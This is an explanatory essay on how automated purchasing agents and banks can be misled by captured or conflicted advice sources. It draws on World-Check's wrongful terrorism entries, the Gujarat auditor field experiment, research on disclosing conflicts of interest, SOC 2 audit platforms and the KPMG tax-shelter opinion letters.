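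A retailer's purchasing agent is not a personal agent, and a joint statement doesn't bind the courts. Still, it would be odd if a retailer were less responsible for software that spends the retailer's money than for software it sells to the public. The retailer may also find it hard to pass the loss on. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) argues that the law on AI agents still has essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

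### Official, private and unofficial sources

Official answers can protect the retailer against penalties, but only under conditions that an agent can easily fail to meet. English courts sometimes hold the tax authority to its advice. In a 1990 case about the tax treatment of bonds, the High Court required that the authority's statement be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" and that the taxpayer have disclosed everything relevant beforehand. A chatbot with a disclaimer fails the first condition, and an agent fails the second if it asks about "a billing query" without mentioning the court judgment.

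A private service offers whatever protection its contract promises, often no more than a refund of the fee. However, written advice from a paid professional can sometimes excuse a tax penalty. A retailer that relies on an unofficial source, such as a forum post or a general chatbot, should assume it will bear the whole loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongly placed order costs the retailer £10,000 in tax and £20,000 in penalties, and that relying on a binding official answer cancels the penalties but not the tax.

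| Source of the "permitted" answer | Chance that it is wrong | Cost to the retailer if it is wrong | Expected cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer that binds the tax authority | 4% | £10,000 | £400 |
| Private database that accepts no liability | 2% | £30,000 | £600 |
| Official chatbot with a disclaimer | 4% | £30,000 | £1,200 |

Relying on the binding answer costs the retailer the least, even though it is wrong twice as often as the private database. But if the rule protects workers or tenants, they suffer twice as many violations when the agent follows the official source instead of the database. An agent that is supposed to obey the law should give some weight to that harm.

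If the agent asks both services and the private database returns "forbidden" with a convincing reason, the retailer may no longer be able to claim that it reasonably relied on the official "permitted". A firm that cared only about penalties might then tell its agent to stop after the first official yes. That would be a bad policy, because it would deliberately keep the agent from catching errors. An agent that finds such a conflict would do better to send both answers to the authority and ask for a written reply.

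It is also unclear whether a company counts as having believed an answer that only its software read. A defence based on reliance would at least require evidence of what happened, so the retailer should have the agent save the exact question, the facts it supplied, the full answer with any disclaimer, the name of the body that gave it and the date. MyCity's users would have needed such records after February 2026 because the chatbot was no longer available to query.

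## A risk database that many banks consulted: World-Check and the captured source

World-Check is a private database that banks use to decide whom to accept as customers. A wrong entry in it can be worth a lot to someone, whereas nobody profited from the MyCity chatbot's wrong answers. Laws on money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions require banks to know who their customers are, and the penalties for breaking them are large. HSBC paid $1.9 billion after a US Senate investigation into its dealings with drug traffickers and sanctioned countries.

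In 2015, Thomson Reuters owned World-Check, and 49 of the world's 50 largest banks used it, according to *Why did HSBC shut down bank accounts?* (Meisel and Oborne, 2015). The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) now owns it. The database has more than 10,000 customers and five million records, according to *LSEG World-Check* (Koura, 2024).

### How analysts compile entries

About 35% of the data comes from sanctions and other official lists, according to LSEG's brochure. The rest covers people in prominent public posts, their relatives and associates, and anyone the media have linked to certain crimes. Analysts list people who have been convicted and people who have only been accused, investigated or questioned, though the company says its records always make the difference clear. Tax evasion is among the crimes, so the purchasing agent's supplier could have an entry while its appeal was still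 pending.

The company therefore classifies people as well as reporting what governments have decided. Statewatch's *Terrorism Database Used by Governments and Banks Leaked Online* reprints a passage in which the company boasted of identifying more than 180 entities in 2012 before the US Treasury put them on its sanctions list. Officially, the banks still make the decision. LSEG's *World-Check Privacy Statement* (2025) says that users cannot rely on an entry alone and must check its accuracy themselves. But a former World-Check executive told VICE News in 2016 that a bank's compliance officer was unlikely to order the deeper report needed for such a check.

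World-Check's staff did not check much either. Three of them told VICE News that the company had no list of approved sources for allegations, and that the person writing a profile chose its sources and category. One senior employee said reviewers got through 300 to 600 profiles a day, or one every 48 to 96 seconds over eight hours. The company replied that it used only reputable sources for allegations, and used blogs only to support details such as a date of birth.

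At least some profiles contradict that reply. The allegations in the "terrorism" entry for Mohamed Iqbal Asaria, a former adviser to the Bank of England, came entirely from two blogs, and the person who ran one had written the piece on the other. VICE News saw only dozens of the more than 93,000 profiles then in the "terrorism" category, so its investigation shows that the rules were sometimes broken but not how often.

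LSEG says its analysts now review 170,000 records a month. At that rate, reviewing all five million once would take almost two and a half years.

### The mosque's bank account

In July 2014 HSBC wrote to Finsbury Park Mosque in north London to say it was closing the mosque's account because serving it now fell "outside of our risk appetite". The letter gave no further explanation and no right of appeal. Civil Society reported that this was the mosque's only account. Several other banks then refused to take the mosque on, and it ended up with a small Islamic bank.

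The mosque first heard of its World-Check entry eleven months later, when the BBC called. The company had put the mosque in the category "terrorism". Much of the entry dealt with the years when Abu Hamza, a cleric who sympathised with al-Qaeda, controlled the mosque. A new committee had taken over in 2005 with the approval of the police, and there had been no suggestion of terrorist involvement since. The entry mentioned this, but Meisel and Oborne had to read carefully to find it. An agent that reads the full text might have noticed the change, but one that reads only the category field would have refused the mosque at once. Meisel and Oborne also found that the database's sources included Wikipedia, a blog called Muslim Brotherhood Watch, and WAM, a news agency close to the government of the United Arab Emirates.

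The mosque sued for libel in March 2016. On 1 February 2017 Thomson Reuters apologised in the High Court and admitted that it had falsely alleged that the mosque had continued links to terrorism. The agreed text, in Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017), refers to "substantial damages", which IBTimes UK (2017) put at £10,000. The company also paid the mosque's legal costs.

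That proves the entry was wrong, but it is less certain that the entry led HSBC to close the account. The mosque itself only "infers" this in the statement, and HSBC has never explained its decision. The British government had announced a review of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, three months before the letters went out, and a senior official told Meisel and Oborne that there was "a definite connection" between the review and the closures. Banking experts said the review had made banks nervous but the government had not pressed them to close accounts. The entry probably contributed, at least to the later refusals, but nobody has proved how much.

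### What states have done and what people allege

HSBC sent the same letter to the Cordoba Foundation, a British think tank that works on relations between Muslims and the West. World-Check listed it under "terrorism" too, and cited the UAE as its source. The UAE had put the foundation on its terror list, as it does with some political opponents. Britain had not. British authorities can freeze the accounts of terrorism suspects, but they never froze those of any organisation that HSBC dropped.

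So a government whose list World-Check accepts can create an entry by adding a name to that list, without bribing an analyst or breaking into a server. The entry was accurate in the narrow sense that the UAE had listed the foundation, but the heading "terrorism" turned one government's view of its opponents into a warning to banks around the world.

States can also influence the press that analysts rely on for the rest of their material. Philippin and Rouget, in *Leaked data shows extent of UAE's meddling in France*, used internal documents to show that UAE intelligence hired Alp Services, a Swiss private-intelligence firm that aimed to publish or influence a hundred articles a year. Between 2018 and 2020, an invented blogger, "Tanya Klein", wrote 15 posts against Qatar and the Muslim Brotherhood on a site run by the French news outlet Mediapart. Mediapart's moderators deleted the posts as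 suspicious, but a French magazine had already quoted one in an article that stayed online. Alp boasted to its client that it was behind the article, but the magazine denied any contact with the firm. An analyst who later found the article would have seen an ordinary press report.

Whether articles of this kind changed a particular World-Check entry needs separate proof, such as the entry's dates and list of sources. Several people have made related accusations:

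- Hazim Nada, an oil trader, is suing the UAE and Alp for $2.77 billion over what the complaint calls a "dark" publicity campaign. Nada's lawyers, according to Dawn's *UAE sued in $2.8bn US lawsuit over ‘dark PR’ disinformation op*, say that it bankrupted the trader's company. These are one side's claims.
- Majed al-Zeer, a Palestinian activist in Britain, won a settlement over a "terrorism" entry. The Organization for World Peace's *Leading Palestinian Activist Wins Payout After Terror Blacklist* reports the lawyers' view that the entry rested on an Israeli claim that al-Zeer worked for Hamas. The company changed the category but kept the record, and a settlement does not decide whether such a claim is true.

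None of this shows that a state controls World-Check. Old press reports and hasty reviewing are enough to explain the mosque's entry. The Cordoba Foundation's entry comes closer to capture, because World-Check's policy on sources gives the UAE a lasting influence over what banks read.

### Why capture pays

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a few firms each gain a great deal from a rule while millions of customers each lose too little to fight it. The same reasoning applies to a database. Suppose, with invented figures, that slanted entries are worth £200,000 a year to one interested party and cost each of 10,000 subscribers £50 a year in lost business. Together the subscribers lose £500,000, more than the interested party gains. But if investigating the entries costs £400, no subscriber will spend that to save £50, and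 each would rather another subscriber did it.

Banks have even less reason to check when the error is a wrongful "forbidden". If a small charity's account earns a bank £300 a year and a terrorism-finance scandal would cost it £1 million, closing the account makes financial sense once the bank puts the yearly risk of a scandal above 0.03%. A red label is enough to raise the bank's estimate above that level.

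Stigler's argument leaves out the person named in the entry, who also has a great deal at stake and would gladly pay for an investigation. Secrecy keeps that person from challenging the entry. Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* reports that, according to the mosque's lawyers, World-Check's terms forbade subscribers to share entries with outsiders. Yet World-Check also told subscribers to verify the information with the person concerned before acting on it, which a bank could hardly do without sharing the entry.

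Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, also economists, added hidden information in a 1991 model. In it, a regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature cannot see, and the firm will pay the regulator to stay silent, up to what that silence is worth to the firm. The legislature can reward the regulator for reporting, or change the rules so that silence is worth less to the firm. World-Check's analysts are in a similar position to the regulator, since they know how weak the evidence for an entry is and most banks never look. The second remedy applies quite well to World-Check, because influencing a category label would be worth much less if banks stopped closing accounts over it.

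### A genuine record with a valid signature

A captured source has its publisher's approval, unlike a poisoned document, whose altered text the publisher would disown. If an agent had queried World-Check about the Cordoba Foundation, it would have reached the right server and could have received a record with a valid signature. An auditor could have confirmed that an analyst found the name on a government list and copied it correctly. These checks compare the record with the publisher's intentions or procedures, and the UAE gained its influence through the procedure itself.

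The planted articles combine the two failures. Somebody plants a false story in the press, and an honest analyst summarises it in an authentic entry. An agent can detect this only by tracing the entry to the article, and the article to whoever first made the claim.

### When every bank asks the same database

If 1,000 innocent customers each apply to five banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10% of them, there are 500 wrongful refusals. If the banks judge independently, the chance that all five refuse the same customer is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so practically everyone gets an account. If all five follow one database with the same error rate, there are still 500 wrongful refusals, but every bank refuses the same 100 people, who cannot get an account at any of them. A bank that measures only its own error rate would see no difference, because that rate is 10% in both cases.

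The mosque was in roughly this position, and the problem extended beyond banks. Privacy International's *"Shadowy" risk mitigation industry spreads use of secret databases* lists British police and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, among the users. An outsider who saw several banks and a regulator treat the mosque with suspicion might conclude that the suspicion had some basis, but if they all relied on the same entry, they would count as only one source.

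Agents would make this worse because they can query a database before every transaction. An error that once led a bank to close someone's account could also stop that person's deliveries, insurance and rent payments within a day. Many agents also run on the same few language models (model monoculture), so two retailers that subscribe to different databases could still make the same mistake because the same model misreads both entries.

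Reid and colleagues want governments and companies to prevent failures such as agent populations that "capture shared infrastructure". They also point out that once agents work across organisations, the controls are beyond any single organisation's reach. A retailer can stop using a bad database, but that does little for a supplier whose bank still uses it.

### What the remedies would cost

World-Check already shows subscribers the media sources behind its entries. Publishing them would let outsiders find errors, but it would also spread false accusations much further. It would be better to have the agent read the sources, which human compliance officers rarely have time to do. For Asaria's entry, noticing that one person was behind both blogs would have taken only minutes.

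Telling people that they are listed would let them challenge entries that are now secret. LSEG argues that it has no reliable contact details for them. It states in its privacy statement that users are required to inform anyone they search for, but in the brochure it only "encourages" them to do so. Notice can also warn a money launderer to move the funds. Delaying it in cases under police investigation would reduce that risk, and most entries about politicians and their relatives don't carry it.

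An appeal is useful only if people can win it. Two senior employees told VICE News in 2016 that they had seen no successful challenge to a "terrorism" entry in more than eight years. Some of those listed later succeeded through lawsuits. People can now request a copy of their data and ask for corrections free of charge. LSEG decides these requests itself, but people can then complain to a data-protection regulator. Companies had fewer rights at the time of the mosque's case. The Brett Wilson Media Law Blog (2017) explains that the Data Protection Act 1998 covered only living individuals, so an incorporated charity like the mosque could not use it to demand a copy of its entry.

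An independent appeal body would cost £5 million a year, or £500 per subscriber, if one in a thousand of the five million listed parties appealed each year and each case cost £1,000. By comparison, the largest subscriptions cost over $1 million a year, according to a 2013 analysis. The body would need to limit repeated appeals, because wealthy criminals can afford better lawyers than a mosque can. Deleting a record does not reopen a closed bank account, so the body would also have to send each correction to everyone who had received the old entry.

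Rivals to a dominant database would compete for the banks' business rather than for the approval of the people they list. Banks fear missing a terrorist far more than wrongly refusing a charity, so rivals would probably compete by listing more names. They would also likely copy the same government lists and newspapers. Competition would help more if regulators published each database's rate of wrongful entries, but somebody would have to pay to measure it.

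Those affected could also have seats on the body that sets the criteria for inclusion. Charities and small firms might have objected to the use of anonymous blogs long before a court case. But most listed people don't know they are listed, some are criminals, and well-organised groups would be the first to claim the seats. Choosing members by lot, like jurors, would help keep those groups from taking over, though the members would need time and training to judge sources in dozens of languages.

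Without waiting for these reforms, the retailer can instruct its purchasing agent to refuse an order automatically only if the supplier is on a sanctions list that legally binds the retailer, and to confirm the listing on the government's own website. For any other entry, the agent would look up who made the accusation and when, ask the supplier for its side, and pass serious cases to an employee. This would delay some orders and occasionally alert a guilty supplier, but a foreign government could no longer cut off a supplier just by adding it to a list.

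## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: a field experiment on conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest can bias an advisor without the deliberate effort a government needs to influence a risk database. Auditors are a common example, because in most industries the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different one the next year.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes that arrangement. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

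### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to file an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits the plant in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant hired and paid the firm.

The High Court included several safeguards when it introduced the scheme. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports. The regulator was also willing to punish plants, and had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the experiment.

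Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

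1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

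Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### Reports just under the limit

The problem is clearest in the readings for dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it.

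| | Control plants | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Plants cleaning up just enough to pass doesn't explain the bunching, because the colleges' readings didn't bunch below the limit. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because it costs an auditor less to write down an inconspicuous number than to measure a low one.

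The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than under the old one.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

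The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% received a closure notice or lost their utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. So honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

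The size of the average fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few control plants had very high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

In both groups, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, so more honest auditing would not help with those plants.

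### What the combined reforms cannot separate

The plants under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports from control plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for the rechecks is weaker. An audit firm's reports on control plants became more accurate after the colleges had visited one of the plants it audited.

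Extra income alone doesn't seem to have made auditors honest, since firms that earned the higher fees still reported differently at control plants. So a retailer that copied only the flat fee couldn't expect the same results. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### When honesty pays

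The reforms make more sense together if one writes the auditor's incentive as an inequality. An advisor who cares only about money reports honestly when

chance of detection × penalty > future fees that honesty costs

Suppose an auditor finds a plant over the limit. If it reports this honestly, it would lose this client and another that hears about it, together worth 80,000 rupees. If it files a false report, it could lose its certificate, worth 300,000 rupees in future profit, but the regulator catches only 2% of false reports. The expected penalty for a false report is therefore 0.02 × 300,000 = 6,000 rupees, much less than the 80,000 rupees the auditor would lose by reporting honestly.

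An auditor that makes up its readings also saves the cost of taking them, which Duflo and colleagues estimate at about 26,000 rupees, so that saving belongs on the right-hand side too. The other figures here are invented. That includes the penalty, because no penalty was set in the experiment's first year.

| Arrangement | Expected penalty for a false report | Gain from a false report | Does honesty pay? |
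|---|---|---|---|
| The plant chooses and pays the auditor | 2% × 300,000 = 6,000 | 80,000 + 26,000 = 106,000 | No |
| Rechecks only | 20% × 300,000 = 60,000 | 106,000 | No |
| Random assignment and central pay only | 2% × 300,000 = 6,000 | 26,000 | No |
| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | 20% × 300,000 = 60,000 | 26,000 | Yes |
| All of these and accuracy pay | 20% × 475,000 = 95,000 | 26,000 | Yes |

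Rechecks raise the chance of detection. Random assignment and central pay remove future fees from the right-hand side, because the plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Accuracy pay raises the penalty. An auditor who drops from the best half to the worst quarter loses 17,500 rupees per audit, or 175,000 over ten audits. A generous fee also raises the penalty, because the auditor has more to lose.

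With these figures, neither rechecks nor random assignment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues reach the same conclusion without figures, arguing that a reputation for leniency stays valuable as long as plants choose their auditors, and that without monitoring an auditor could simply pocket a higher fee. A plant could still offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to exceed 34,000 rupees under the fourth arrangement and 69,000 under the fifth.

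The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps some auditors honest even when honesty loses them money. It also leaves out bias that the advisor doesn't notice. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial however hard they try. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can still make auditing much more honest, but inventing a dust reading is deliberate. Incentives may have less effect on an advisor who sincerely reads a vague rule in the client's favour.

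### Whether disclosure is enough

Making an advisor disclose a conflict of interest is much cheaper than reorganising a market. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure.

In Gujarat, everybody knew that the firms paid their own auditors, and the regulator discounted the reports so heavily that its reviews had become mostly a formality. This kept the regulator from believing false reports, but also made honest ones useless.

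Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisors who had seen it more closely. Some advisors earned more when the estimates were high. When this was disclosed, the advisors exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough. The advisors felt freer to mislead after giving a warning, and they also had a reason to inflate their figures to offset the expected discount.

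Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds £20. Without disclosure, the advisor suggests £24 and the client believes it. With disclosure, the advisor suggests £30 and the client cautiously takes off £3. The client's estimate is then £7 too high instead of £4.

A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both reasons for the exaggeration in separate studies. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisors a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring when clients want leniency, as in Gujarat, where auditors competed by selling passing reports at low prices.

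Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is deliberately lying. Cain worked on the original study, so he isn't neutral, but the objection is reasonable. For example, a patient whose doctor discloses a payment from a drug company can't tell whether the payment affected the prescription.

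An agent might discount advice more consistently than a person would, but it would need to know how much to discount it. A disclosure such as "We earn a commission on approved orders" doesn't include an error rate. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because the retailer can use it to decide which services to test first.

### Who pays for Norm Ai

Companies can already buy automated advice about rules. Norm Ai, a New York company, turns regulations into AI agents that check a client's marketing, contracts and internal messages, including text that other AI systems wrote. It also has a law firm, Norm Law, which initially focused on financial-services clients, according to PYMNTS's *Legal AI Firm Norm Ai Lands $50 Million Blackstone Investment*.

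The clients pay for this service. They manage more than $30 trillion between them, according to a Norm Ai figure repeated in Pulse 2.0's *Norm Ai*, so they evidently include some very large financial firms. Many of the investors come from the same industry. In a March 2025 announcement, Norm Ai (2025) listed Vanguard, Blackstone and the venture arms of Citi, New York Life and TIAA among them. In Norm Ai's statement on an earlier funding round, the head of New York Life's venture arm called the product "a game-changing opportunity for our industry". A later round raised $120 million and valued the company at $1.2 billion, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Norm Ai in the deal and also invested in the company.

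Financial firms pay for a service that interprets the rules they have to follow, and some also own part of it. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any answer is biased. The incentives also differ from those in Gujarat, where a plant wanted a false report because the regulator would read it. A bank that asks whether an advertisement is legal will normally read the answer itself and may have to pay a penalty if a "permitted" turns out to be wrong, so it has a good reason to want the truth.

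That reason is weaker if the bank wants the answer mainly to show someone else. An investigator who finds an illegal advertisement may treat the bank more leniently if a respected service had approved it. The bank then benefits from a service that looks strict but approves readily, which is roughly what the plants in Gujarat were paying for. The same applies to a retailer that keeps its agent's advisories mainly as a defence.

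### Security audits and the platforms that arrange them

SOC 2 reports are closer to the Gujarat audits. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses how well a company protects the data it handles. The audited company pays for the report, but its customers rely on it. A purchasing agent might ask a new supplier for one before sending it order data, and the retailer might ask a lookup service for one too.

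Many companies now prepare for these audits with software that collects the evidence, and some software providers also refer them to an auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* advises auditors who have business arrangements with such providers to examine the terms closely. The journal's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that people could question an auditor's independence if the referring platform promises clients a favourable result. The American accountants' professional body has also found a problem with the audit work. One of its vice-presidents says in the journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely on these platforms "too heavily" and don't apply the judgment the standards require.

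Referrals can make the right-hand side of the inequality much larger. An auditor who disappoints one plant loses that client and perhaps a few others, but one who gets 200 audits a year from a single platform could lose all of them by being strict, if the platform drops auditors who slow its customers down. The platform could also use this power to enforce honesty, by rechecking reports and dropping auditors who pass everyone.

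In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused one such platform, the start-up Delve, of producing fraudulent audit reports. The accusations remain unproven, and Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still called them allegations in May. Delve denies them. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, blames a cyberattack and a smear campaign that used fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

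Delve's own statements are more useful here than the accusations against it. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the company says customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms. Kaushik concedes that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company says it has removed audit firms that didn't meet its standards, stopped automation that interacts with audits, and offered customers free repeat audits. These statements confirm that a platform can decide which auditors its customers see, though they don't prove fraud. A buyer who receives a SOC 2 report should therefore ask who chose the auditor and whether the platform arranged the work.

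### What a retailer can copy

A single retailer can't assign auditors at random across an industry, but a regulator or trade association could do so for lookup services. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat experiment, so a permanent scheme would need another source for the central pool, such as a levy on users.

The retailer can still change each term of the inequality for its own service. It can pay a flat fee under a fixed-term contract, so the service loses no income by answering "forbidden". Someone outside purchasing can decide on renewal, because purchasing managers have targets to meet and may prefer a service that rarely objects. The contract can include a bonus for accuracy and a refund for serious errors.

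Rechecking need not take much time. Suppose the purchasing agent has 25 doubtful orders a night, and each night a lawyer spends 20 minutes rechecking one "permitted" answer chosen at random. If one in ten of these answers is wrong, the lawyer has a 96% chance of finding at least one error within 30 nights. Even an honest service makes mistakes, so the lawyer should also recheck some "forbidden" answers, because frequent wrong approvals with hardly any wrong refusals would suggest a bias towards approval. The service must not know in advance which answers the lawyer will recheck.

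If the service gives risk scores, the retailer can also check them for the pattern from Gujarat. If the agent may order from any supplier scoring below 50, an unusual number of scores between 45 and 49 is a reason to recheck those suppliers first.

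## Tax-shelter opinions: shopping for the answer one wants

Plants in Gujarat paid for audit reports that would satisfy a regulator, and around 2000 wealthy Americans paid for legal opinions with a similar purpose. Accounting and law firms sold them tax shelters, which are complicated transactions meant to reduce tax, often by creating a loss that exists only on paper. The shelters came with opinion letters, in which a lawyer or accountant stated that the tax treatment would probably survive a challenge by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

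The opinion letter could protect the buyer from a penalty even if the IRS disagreed with it. US law adds a 20% penalty to tax underpaid through negligence, unless the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Relying on a professional's advice can be enough. Suppose a shelter saves $4 million in tax and the IRS later rejects it. The buyer owes the $4 million plus interest, which is roughly what paying on time would have cost. A valid opinion spares the buyer a further $800,000 penalty. With that protection, the buyer has little to lose apart from the fee, so even a shelter that will probably fail is worth a try.

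According to Rostain's *Sheltering Lawyers*, the market in abusive tax shelters began growing rapidly in the mid-1990s and cost the Treasury tens of billions of dollars a year. Individual tax lawyers were deeply involved, but their professional bodies supported reforms, including a duty to investigate before writing a shelter opinion.

### KPMG and Jenkens & Gilchrist

KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, admitted in August 2005 to taking part in a fraud. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) reports that the fraud generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax. According to the charges, the firm targeted people who needed at least $10 or $20 million in losses and set its fee as a percentage of the loss they wanted.

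KPMG admitted that its opinion letters on four shelters were false in many respects. For example, the letters stated that clients wanted to invest or diversify their portfolios, when they actually wanted a tax loss. Anyone who accepted those statements was applying tax law to false premises.

Prosecutors also alleged that KPMG's leaders approved the shelters after the firm's own tax experts warned that the shelters were close to frivolous. One KPMG tax professional recommended in an e-mail that the firm charge a lot of money for its opinion, because the IRS would clearly regard the transaction as a tax shelter. If the allegations are right, buyers didn't need to shop for a favourable opinion, because KPMG had heard several opinions from its own staff and passed on only the favourable one. A judge later dismissed the charges against most of the individual defendants because prosecutors had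 pressured KPMG to stop paying their legal fees, but that did not affect the firm's own admissions.

The law professor Calvin Johnson compared KPMG's internal deliberations on one type of shelter with the many evaluations by independent tax professionals. KPMG had concluded that the shelter would probably win, while the profession reached a consensus against it. Johnson wasn't neutral, because he had agreed to testify for buyers who were suing to recover their costs. Still, honest disagreement probably doesn't explain why the firm selling the shelter was almost alone in its opinion.

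KPMG agreed to pay $456 million, including $128 million for its fees from the four shelters. Those fees equaled about 1.2% of the false losses. The agreement also banned the firm from selling ready-made tax products, restricted fees not based on hourly rates, and put the firm under an outside monitor for three years.

Jenkens & Gilchrist, a law firm that once had more than 600 lawyers, admitted in March 2007 that it had marketed fraudulent tax shelters and issued fraudulent opinions. In a statement included in *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement with Jenkens & Gilchrist* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2007), the firm conceded that its managers had placed too much trust in the Chicago lawyers who led the shelter practice and had even defended their opinions in public. The firm accepted a $76 million penalty. About two thirds of its lawyers left during the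 investigation, and it closed. The IRS (2007) estimated that the firm's advice had affected 1,400 investors, who would owe interest and penalties despite the opinions they had bought.

Two months later another law firm, Sidley Austin, paid $39.4 million for promoting abusive shelters and failing to register them, as the IRS (2007) announced.

### When a taxpayer may rely on advice

The usual test for relying on private advice comes from a case in the US Tax Court about New Jersey doctors. Their practices paid large sums into insurance plans and deducted the payments. On paper the money bought only life insurance for the current year, but much of it built up savings that the doctors could later take out. When the IRS imposed penalties, the doctors replied that they had relied on opinion letters, accountants and insurance brokers. Judge Laro, in *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r*, held that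 a taxpayer who makes this argument must prove three things:

1. The advisor was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify relying on them.
2. The taxpayer gave the advisor the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the advisor's judgment.

The doctors proved none of them. Their "professional" was an insurance salesman who stood to profit from the sale. They produced no opinion letter from a competent, independent tax professional and no credible evidence that any of them had read one. Accountants had prepared their tax returns, but that didn't mean the accountants had approved every item. One doctor had shown an accountant some material about the plan, and the accountant had reservations, though the doctor considered none of them "major". The promoters had also paid a real medical society about $25,000 to endorse one of the plans,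 so its endorsement was not a sign of independent advice.

Courts still apply the test. Jordan (2013), in *Neal Crispin v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, upheld a penalty against a shelter buyer who had not reasonably relied on an independent and qualified professional. Tax Stringer, a magazine for New York accountants, describes a more lenient decision. A couple hired an advisor they believed was a former IRS agent, who told them they could deduct their daughter's college tuition by passing it through a company. The court said this might have been "too good to be true" in other circumstances, but sided with the couple on reliance.

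The purchasing agent's "billing query" would fail the second requirement. It is less clear whether software can be a "competent professional", so a retailer that wants this protection may need a named lawyer to vouch for the lookup service.

### The 2004 law on interested advisors

In 2004, Congress went further for certain transactions that taxpayers have to report to the IRS. Under section 6664 of the tax law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), an opinion cannot establish that a taxpayer reasonably believed in a tax treatment if the advisor

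- played a paid part in organising, managing, promoting or selling the transaction, or is related to someone who did,
- takes money for it from another firm with a paid advisory role in the transaction, or
- earns a fee that depends on the tax benefits surviving.

The law also disqualifies an opinion that relies on unreasonable assumptions or leaves out relevant facts. The taxpayer's belief that the shelter will work must rest on the merits, not on how rarely the IRS audits such returns.

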